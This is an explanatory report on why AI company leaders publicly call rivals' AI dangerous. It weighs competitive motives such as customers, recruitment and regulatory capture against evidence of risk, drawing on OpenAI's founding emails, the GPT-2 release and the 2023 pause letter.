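# When AI leaders call their rivals' AI dangerous: competitive motives and the evidence of risk

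## How a company can gain by calling a rival's AI dangerous

Since 2014, people who run or fund artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly warned that a competitor's AI is unsafe, often while building or selling their own. In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, told people not to use OpenAI's ChatGPT, which he linked to nine deaths. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system of Musk's car company Tesla, Newsmax reported. Either man may have been right about the other's product, but each also stood to gain if the public believed him. Musk was selling a competing chatbot and suing OpenAI for as much as $134 billion, and Altman was defending his company's best-known product.

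Sometimes a leader or funder of one AI company says publicly that a competitor's AI, or the way the competitor builds AI, is dangerous. If listeners act on the statement, the speaker's company may gain customers, staff, investment, a stronger position in court or more favourable rules. The prospect of such a gain is a competitive motive. It does not make the statement false, so an outsider who wants to know whether the AI is dangerous has to look beyond the speaker's interests.

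### The companies and their leaders

Seven companies appear most often in these disputes. Most of them build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The table describes the companies as of December 2026.

| Company | Leader | Main product | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | ChatGPT | Anthropic, Google |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Claude | OpenAI, Google |
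| Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) | Demis Hassabis | Gemini | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| SpaceX (AI division: SpaceXSI, formerly xAI) | Elon Musk | Grok | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg; Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Muse | OpenAI, Google |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella; Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI | Copilot | Google, OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Chips for training and running AI | AMD, Google |

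Musk merged his company xAI into SpaceX in 2026 and announced the name SpaceXSI in October, as reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). Huang resigned briefly and returned to Nvidia in late November, according to *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Although these companies are rivals, they have financial ties to one another. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in Anthropic.

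### What an accusation can claim

"Dangerous" may refer to harm a product has already done, safeguards it lacks, a future in which people lose control of AI, or the character and intentions of the people in charge. Outsiders can check some of these claims far better than others.

Past harm leaves evidence in crash reports, court filings and official inquiries. Newsmax reported that when Musk and Altman clashed, OpenAI faced several lawsuits in California alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had just opened a formal investigation into Grok over sexualized images of minors. An outsider can establish that someone died and had been using a product, but it is harder to establish that the product caused the death. Some users of any very popular chatbot will die by suicide whatever it tells them, so a count of deaths means little without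 the number of users and some idea of what would have happened without the chatbot. The same is true of a count of car crashes.

Anyone can test the safeguards of a released product by trying to make it misbehave. A few hours of testing Grok, for example, would have helped settle Altman's claim that Musk "shouldn't be talking when it comes to guardrails". For unreleased models and internal controls, the public depends on the system card, in which a developer reports a model's abilities, safety tests and known risks, or on an independent evaluator, a body outside the company that tests its models or checks its practices. The company decides how much an evaluator can see. According to The Indian Express, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. If both companies keep that promise, outsiders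 will be able to check more claims about safeguards.

Nobody can verify a prediction that humans will lose control of AI in advance. *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Wang agreed in November 2026 that humans should retain authority over society's future, but disagreed about whether people could surrender that authority or find it impossible to exercise. Experiments and incidents provide relevant evidence but don't settle the question. An outsider can at least check whether the speaker's earlier predictions came true and whether the speaker has said what evidence would change their mind.

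Charges of bad character or intent are the hardest to test from outside, because most of the evidence is in private messages and meetings. Musk's lawsuit, for example, rested on the charge that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission for commercial gain. Courts can force companies to hand over documents, so litigation is an unusually good, though expensive, source of evidence about intentions. Speakers also tend to combine charges about character with other kinds of claims. A speaker can cite a documented death and leave the audience thinking that a rival's chief executive is reckless, which the death alone cannot establish.

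### How a warning can pay

The most obvious gain is customers. A warning lowers users' trust in the rival's product, some of them leave, and some of those who leave switch to the accuser's product. The gain depends mostly on how many make that switch. If the accuser were the rival's only competitor, nearly all the departing users would switch to its product, but with several large chatbots available they spread out among them, and a few may conclude that all chatbots are unsafe and stop using any. The tactic therefore works best when the accuser can plausibly say that its own product does not have the fault. It can also provoke a similar accusation in return, as Musk found.

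Calling a rival's AI dangerous can also help a company attract staff and investors. Relatively few people can build frontier models, and some of them care a lot about safety. In 2024, several OpenAI researchers resigned after raising concerns about governance and risk management. A company with a reputation for caution is more likely to hire such people, and that reputation stands out more when a rival looks careless. Investors may also value caution, since accidents can bring lawsuits and bans.

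The sums at stake have become very large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders together held about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A one percent change in the share price would change the value of their combined holding by about $1.5 billion. These figures measure the size of the founders' financial interest but are not evidence that anyone shaped a warning to serve it.

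A company can also gain, less visibly, through regulation. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company may prefer raising its competitors' costs to undercutting their prices. A price war loses the company money immediately in exchange for uncertain profits later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the company can then charge more or sell more. The paper gives the example of a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing.

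Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Suppose a new rule raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by ΔMC and the dominant firm's average cost per unit by ΔAC. The small firms cut their output. If the dominant firm keeps its own output unchanged, then for small changes the market price rises by

Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where s is how strongly the small firms' output responds to price and d is how strongly customers' purchases do. The rule pays for the dominant firm when Δp is larger than ΔAC.

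In a hypothetical example, the rule costs the small firms $4 a unit and the dominant firm $1. If customers and small firms respond equally strongly to price, the price rises by $2, and the dominant firm earns $1 more per unit even after its own added cost. If customers respond four times as strongly as the small firms do, the price rises by only 80 cents, and the dominant firm earns 20 cents less per unit. So a firm that hopes to gain by burdening its rivals needs to know how strongly both groups respond to price.

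In AI, the obvious candidate for such a rule is compulsory safety testing before release. Testing is a fixed cost, meaning it costs roughly the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million, so a small developer pays more per customer. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the older theory concentrated on costs that vary with output, then turns to fixed costs.

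The argument explains some accusations better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are both very large, so a testing rule that covered both would do little to favour one over the other. In July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, and all three favoured independent testing and a US-led body (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). If those plans raise anyone's relative costs, the companies most likely to lose are smaller developers and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, made that complaint when he wrote that "protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal'". In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, even a rule that burdens all the established firms equally can raise their joint profits if newcomers find the industry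 hard to enter and customers keep buying at higher prices.

A warning can also work as advertising. Someone who says a rival's AI could overpower humanity implies that AI that powerful is close, and he usually sells something similar. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said in April 2026 that Anthropic was very good at two things, releasing products and "scaring people", and he called the company's strategy regulatory capture through fear. The advertising motive better explains a company's warnings about its own models than its warnings about a competitor's, because the latter also advertise the competitor.

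### Bootleggers, Baptists and regulatory capture

Companies that ask for rules usually have allies. *Bootleggers and Baptists* described such coalitions in 1983, when its author, the economist Bruce Yandle, was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. While reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, Yandle had been surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He explained this using the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition on Sundays. Officials were content with a law that was easy to administer.

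The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI, with advocates of AI safety as the Baptists. The comparison is useful, but it can't establish whether AI is dangerous, just as bootleggers' profits are not evidence of whether alcohol is harmful. Coalitions against regulation can also combine people who object to state control on principle with people who would have to pay for compliance. And in AI, one person may be both Baptist and bootlegger, believing in the danger and owning shares in a company that would benefit from the regulation.

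Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The idea comes mostly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. He reasoned that companies prefer barriers to entry over subsidies because they have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, describe a weakness in his evidence that also matters for AI. Stigler found that American states set tighter limits on truck weights where railway hauls were short and trucks therefore competed most with trains. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But long hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a government concerned only with safety might have set the same limits.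 We can't tell why a rule exists just from who profits from it, and a rule can benefit both an industry and the public.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. In early 2024 they interviewed experts on US AI policy, none of whom, as far as they knew, worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts feared weak rules or none at all, whereas the popular charge is that large companies seek strict ones. Wei and colleagues also observe that some business figures who allege capture seem to have their own interests in mind.

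For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of tactics that enable regulatory capture. The most common argument for those tactics, found in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The study does not measure how much capture occurs, and a quarter of the articles came from a set that experts had gathered with the subject in mind. Still, it is a reason to be as suspicious of leaders who say AI is safe and needs no new rules as of leaders who say the opposite. Huang, for instance, rejects predictions of an AI apocalypse as poorly grounded in science, and his company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

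### When belief and interest point the same way

A competitor's warning can still be sincere. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that somebody will build it regardless has a reason to start a company, either to build it first or to build it more carefully. That founder will regard competitors as careless, since their carelessness was the reason for starting the company. The industry would be full of founders who accuse their rivals whether they were all sincere or all cynical, so an accuser's ownership of a competing company doesn't show whether the accusation is sincere.

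Amodei is the clearest example. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, portrays him as believing that he is building something like the atomic bomb and must get there before the reckless do. VandeHei finds it unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman, whom Amodei deeply distrusts. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company's stronger finances only strengthened its resolve. A sincere founder would say that, but so would one trying to reassure customers and regulators, and it is easy to say. A delayed product or a refused contract would be better evidence, because the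 company would be giving up revenue.

Even a sincere warning can be unreliable. People easily believe what benefits them, so a founder may come to believe that competitors are reckless partly because it suits him. An honest speaker can also be wrong about the danger.

Competitors do, however, know things that outsiders do not. They train similar systems, run into similar failures and hire one another's former employees. Musk was an early backer and board member of OpenAI, and Amodei was its research director in 2019. Wei and colleagues list industry's technical expertise among the good reasons for regulators to listen to companies. But this knowledge goes out of date. Musk left OpenAI in 2018, years before ChatGPT existed. An accuser can also use inside knowledge to single out a weakness that his own product does not share.

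An outsider therefore needs to do more than judge the accuser's honesty, and should ask in each case what exactly the accuser claimed, what they stood to gain if people believed it, what their own company was doing at the time, and what later evidence showed.

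## Warnings about Google and the founding of rival laboratories, 2014 to 2022

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, for more than $500 million. Musk already owned a small part of it. According to *The control key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Hassabis had told Musk that machines might one day surpass people and perhaps decide to get rid of them. Musk then invested $5 million in the laboratory to keep watch on its work. He seems to have got at least part of his fear of AI from Hassabis, whose laboratory he later treated as the main threat. Isaacson also reports that Musk tried to persuade Hassabis not to sell to Google, because Musk did not want Larry Page, the company's co-founder, to control the future of AI.

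In October 2014 Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) set this remark beside the launch of his own AI company nine years later. Musk named no company in the 2014 warning and had no general-purpose AI to sell. He had some commercial interest in the subject, since Tesla was adding driver assistance to its cars while Google tested driverless ones, but frightening people about superhuman AI was unlikely to help Tesla sell many cars.

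### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk and Page were friends, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. At one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley, they argued about whether AI needed safeguards. By Musk's account, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over future digital life-forms. In April 2026, Musk told a jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

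The dates make it doubtful that the argument led to OpenAI. Isaacson puts the argument in 2013, but *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates the party to July 2015, and Musk's testimony also put the conversation in 2015. In May 2015, Altman proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI. If the argument happened that July, it may have strengthened Musk's commitment, but it can't have been the source of the idea.

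Musk is an interested witness, but he isn't the only person to have described Page's views. *Life 3.0* describes Page arguing passionately that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk told an interviewer Page was "quite cavalier" about the danger. These accounts of Page's attitude give an outsider little evidence about whether DeepMind's systems, the best known of which played Atari video games at the time, were unsafe.

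Musk appealed to the government before he helped found a laboratory. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes his account of a private meeting with President Obama in May 2015, at which Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. He came away thinking that Obama understood but would do nothing. A person frightened of AI would ask for rules, but rules would also have restrained Google, then the leader, more than anyone else.

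### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The founders wrote them years before anyone sued and had less reason to impress one another than to impress customers or regulators. But the collection is incomplete because the two sides in the lawsuit chose what to release, some passages remain blacked out, and the founders also talked by phone.

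On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while researchers earned start-up-like pay, and he promised to support all regulation.

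In that email, Altman expressed both fear and a wish to win, since he treated beating Google as a safety measure. He did not explain why Google would be careless or why his own group would be more careful. Anyone who trusts himself more than he trusts the current leader can make the same argument, and several people later did.

In June Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also proposed delaying his planned public letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. The delay would have linked the call for rules to the new laboratory, which would have been good publicity, but a letter from people building AI might also have carried more weight. By November Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

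As OpenAI's launch approached, the founders wrote mostly about hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. He wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, put his contributions at less than $45 million. On 11 December, launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and reported that people were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

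The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, argues that OpenAI's founders had profit in mind from the start, despite having no business model. It also describes talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as a tool for marketing and recruitment. The emails support the point about recruitment. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that one candidate earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares. The candidate was close to accepting OpenAI's standard offer, worth about $300,000. A mission that lets an employer pay half a million dollars less is a considerable competitive advantage, but it works only if the researchers believe in it, and the founders may have believed in it too.

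Musk answered Brockman that OpenAI should pay whatever it took. Otherwise, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind", which was causing him "extreme mental stress". He added that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had little reason to fake distress to a colleague who already shared his aims. But he was partly distressed about losing, and he named no experiment or missing safeguard at DeepMind in the email.

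The founders were less candid in public about openness. In its early publicity, OpenAI presented sharing its research as a way to keep AI's power from concentrating in a few hands. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Two months later, in a draft reply to Wired magazine, Brockman did acknowledge that OpenAI might one day hold back a dangerous technology, but he did not mention recruitment.

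### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk's quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg offers a comparison, because Musk was not yet selling a competing chatbot. In April 2016 a journalist sent Musk's office remarks in which Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and accused some people of fearmongering. Musk replied that every powerful technology is a double-edged sword, and that no single company or person should control AI. He ended this general statement about caution by recommending his own laboratory: "That is why we created OpenAI."

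The dispute became widely known in July 2017. On 15 July, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and that they should regulate it before it did harm. Eight days later, Zuckerberg said in a live video that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

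Both men had interests at stake. Facebook relied on AI to run its network and had a large research laboratory, so strict rules would have cost it money. They would also have cost Tesla money, which is some evidence that Musk was sincere. But on 13 July, two days before he addressed the governors, Musk had met Brockman to discuss OpenAI's future. According to Brockman's messages, Musk said that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. Musk was therefore considering whether to turn his own laboratory into a business while he was warning the public about AI. The public did not know about that conversation, so anyone who judged Musk's motives by the products he sold would have missed his growing commercial interest in AI.

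Neither man relied on evidence that the public could examine. Zuckerberg pointed to benefits such as better medical diagnosis, and Musk pointed to a future risk. Both could have been right, since a technology can improve diagnosis now and become dangerous later.

### Who would control the new laboratory

By 2017, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that progress required far more computing power than donors would fund. The founders and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company, then fell out over who would run it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) says that Musk demanded majority ownership, control and the chief executive's job, and that he told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI published that account while Musk was suing it, but his own emails support part of it. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the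 company", but that this would change quickly and his influence would fall to 25 percent on a 16-member board.

Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that Musk would give up control. On 20 September they wrote to him and Altman that Musk's proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", said they shared the fear, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They also asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from raising the issue of control earlier.

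Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The letter is better evidence than most accusations between AI leaders. Its writers stood to lose a lot by sending it, since they wanted to keep working with Musk, depended on his money and had a comfortable deal within reach. They also applied to their own side an argument they had previously used only against Google. They had objected that Hassabis might gain sole control of AGI, and the same objection applied to anyone else who might. Musk's fear of Hassabis may have been sincere, but by the same reasoning he may have been wrong to think that his own control would be safer.

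By January 2018 Musk was telling the founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In an email on 31 January, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". He argued that OpenAI's expertise could speed up Tesla's self-driving software, that Tesla would then sell many more vehicles, and that the revenue could pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, calling it exactly right and saying that Tesla was the only path that could "hold a candle to Google".

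This plan to oppose Google would also have made Musk's car company more valuable. In September, Sutskever and Brockman had warned that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. Still, Karpathy's estimate of the costs was reasonable, and OpenAI soon sought billions of dollars from outside. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board that February. In December he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI did raise billions, and in 2022 its ChatGPT, rather than anything from Tesla, caught Google off guard.

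### Caution and competition inside OpenAI

Musk's departure did not settle whether OpenAI should try to win. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, had proposed a coalition of AI laboratories in 2017, and that Brockman replied by discussing how OpenAI would win. A coalition would have tested how seriously the founders took their stated fear of a race, because it offered a way to reduce the danger without beating other laboratories.

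Emails from the period are stronger evidence than an account published nine years later, and Brockman's suggest both competitive motives and concern about safety. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that to keep it OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He listed safety as both a duty and an asset, and may not have seen much difference between them. He also expected OpenAI to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. It did not, which is a reason to be wary of founders who say that their own laboratory is the one that can make AI safe.

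OpenAI did put something like Hedley's idea in writing. In its charter, drafted in April 2018, it promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping the promise would require a large sacrifice, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and how close it was.

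The first big public argument about OpenAI's caution was over GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fluent prose. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a much smaller version, saying people might use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought the company was advertising. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work.

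OpenAI could argue with some justification that withholding the model was consistent with its earlier positions. Sutskever had written privately in 2016 that the company would become less open, and its charter predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. But the timing also gave critics a case. In March 2019, weeks after the announcement, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and Altman told Musk that he was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment. News coverage of a model described as too dangerous to release was useful publicity while OpenAI was seeking money. OpenAI also lost no sales by withholding the model, because it had no commercial product.

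Later events do not settle which reading is right. Two graduate students at Brown University released a reproduction of the full GPT-2 model in August 2019, so the delay gained only a few months. The lack of obvious misuse could mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, that the staged release had given people time to prepare, or that the model was not good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI was probably sincere about the caution and also enjoyed the publicity. Two of the people most involved, Dario Amodei and the policy director Jack Clark, soon left to start a company that made caution central to its reputation.

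### Anthropic leaves OpenAI

Amodei had discussed the dangers of AI in 2013, long before he had a company to promote. He resigned from OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and six former colleagues founded Anthropic. The group had disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization, and Amodei distrusted the way Altman ran the company. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not why he left. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue his own with people he trusted.

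Anthropic justified its existence by arguing that if powerful AI was coming anyway, laboratories focused on safety should be among the leaders, an argument similar to the one in Altman's 2015 email. The company also argued that researchers needed access to the most capable models to study how they go wrong. Its case implied that OpenAI was careless, which was the same concern about Google that had led to OpenAI's founding.

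Critics reply that each new laboratory speeds up the race its founders object to. Whatever the founders intended, it hires researchers, attracts investment and gives competitors another reason to hurry. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's founding principles as giving way to an arms race for market share. The founders can answer that the others would have raced anyway. Both claims are about what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

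Anthropic at least passed up a commercial opportunity in this period. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained an enormous lead in users. Anthropic might not have had the same success, but a company interested only in winning would probably have tried. Anthropic held Claude back for about a year and released it in March 2023, when it could say that the release would no longer push the public frontier forward.

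### Musk's own judgement

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), Musk said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI". Anthropic, he said, had since come out of OpenAI and become the leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, but he had not intended this.

Musk conveniently concluded that, since every option led to faster AI, he could either be sad about it or join in, and he had joined in. Altman had written something similar to him in 2015, but Musk was now using the argument to explain why he was building Grok. He also said that Anthropic's team had left OpenAI because they did not trust Altman, whom he was still fighting in court. He called Amodei, whose company rents computing power from SpaceX, "a very principled person". Musk's admission about his own role deserves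 more weight than either of those remarks because it reflects badly on him.

In the same interview, Musk argued that competitors should test one another's new models for a week or two before release. He said they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to keep one another honest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, notes that Musk's own AI company had not joined the Frontier Model Forum, where six of its competitors already share information about threats. Competitors would look hard for faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them, since a finding of danger could delay a rival's launch.

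Some evidence supports Musk's view that OpenAI sped up AI development. By 2022 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had shown it only to limited groups of users. After ChatGPT's success, Google hurried out its own public chatbot within four months. But Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design underlying all these models, in 2017, and other companies were already training large models based on it. Without OpenAI, the public would probably have got capable chatbots later, but nobody knows how much later.

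## The call for a pause and the charge of regulatory capture, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on public sale, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

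"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but in March 2023 that mostly meant OpenAI's next model. No competitor had publicly matched GPT-4, so the others could have kept training until they caught up, while OpenAI would have had to wait. The letter also quoted OpenAI's own statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

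Even so, a pause might have hurt OpenAI less than it seemed. The company could have kept selling GPT-4, and Altman said that April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Outsiders could not check such claims, which is why the open letter had called for a verifiable pause.

### Musk's signature and his new company

Musk was the best-known signatory, and he was already preparing to compete with OpenAI. Filings and news reports give this order of events in 2023:

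- 27 February: The Information, a technology news site, reported that Musk was recruiting researchers to build a rival to ChatGPT. They included Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project*.
- 9 March: Musk's company X.AI Corp. came into existence in Nevada. The date is in the state business portal's record, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023).
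- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute dated its letter. When the letter became news a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatories, Musk among them, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- 11 April: Business Insider reported that Musk had bought thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train large AI models, for a project at Twitter, which he owned. Data Center Dynamics gave the number as 10,000 and the cost as tens of millions of dollars, and noted that either Musk or Twitter might have been the buyer.
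- 14 April: Reporters found the Nevada filing, which listed Musk as a director, according to AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023).
- 12 July: Musk publicly launched xAI.
- 4 November: xAI released its chatbot, Grok, to a limited number of users.

Musk had formed xAI 13 days before the date on the letter. TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, an account of his 2026 trial against OpenAI, says he signed before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada record rules that out. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him why he had not disclosed the company when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, which does not explain the omission. People who thought he was signing as a worried bystander would have wanted to know about the company.

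The pause also would not have slowed xAI. The company had no model in March, and when it released Grok in November, the model scored above the one behind the original ChatGPT and below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. xAI could have hired, bought chips and trained its model during those eight months while fully complying with the letter.

The chip purchases are weaker evidence than they look. Business Insider's sources thought the project might be meant to improve Twitter's search or advertising, and it is unclear from the reports whether Musk bought the chips before or after he signed.

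These dates do not show why Musk signed the letter. The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026) reported that in a September 2025 deposition he said he signed because "it seemed like a good idea" and denied that his new company was the reason. He had been warning about AI for nine years when he signed. He also did not write the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Musk had, however, given the institute money, which led AFP to call it "Musk-funded".

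Musk also said in June 2023 that he had not thought anyone would agree to a pause (Fortune, 2023). If so, he can hardly have signed in order to hold OpenAI back for six months. But signing a request that he expected everyone to refuse also committed him to very little, and it supported the case he made for xAI that summer. *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* (Dang and Hu, 2023) reports that he accused companies such as OpenAI and Google of developing AI without considering the risks to people, and then presented xAI as the maker of a "good AGI". *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reports that two days after the launch he described xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

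Musk said he had no better option. On xAI's launch day, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think it realistic, NBC San Diego reported. He told another audience that week that he could be either a spectator or a participant, and that a spectator has little influence (Fortune, 2023). Altman had made the same argument to him in 2015, and Anthropic's founders used it in 2021. Musk's version would have been more convincing if he had publicly promised that xAI would join any pause its rivals accepted.

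### The other signatories

Most of the people who signed the letter had no competing company, so Musk's reasons, whatever they were, are weak evidence about the letter as a whole. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,500 professors and more than 1,800 chief executives among the signatories, though few of the executives ran AI laboratories. Two who did were Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which had helped create a popular image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The number of signatories eventually passed 31,000. The early list is not fully reliable, because pranksters added false names before the institute tightened its checks.

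Some signatories had an interest in opposing the pause. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* reported three DeepMind researchers on the early list of signatories and nobody from OpenAI. The three asked for a limit on their own employer's work, so their signatures are better evidence of real concern than Musk's.

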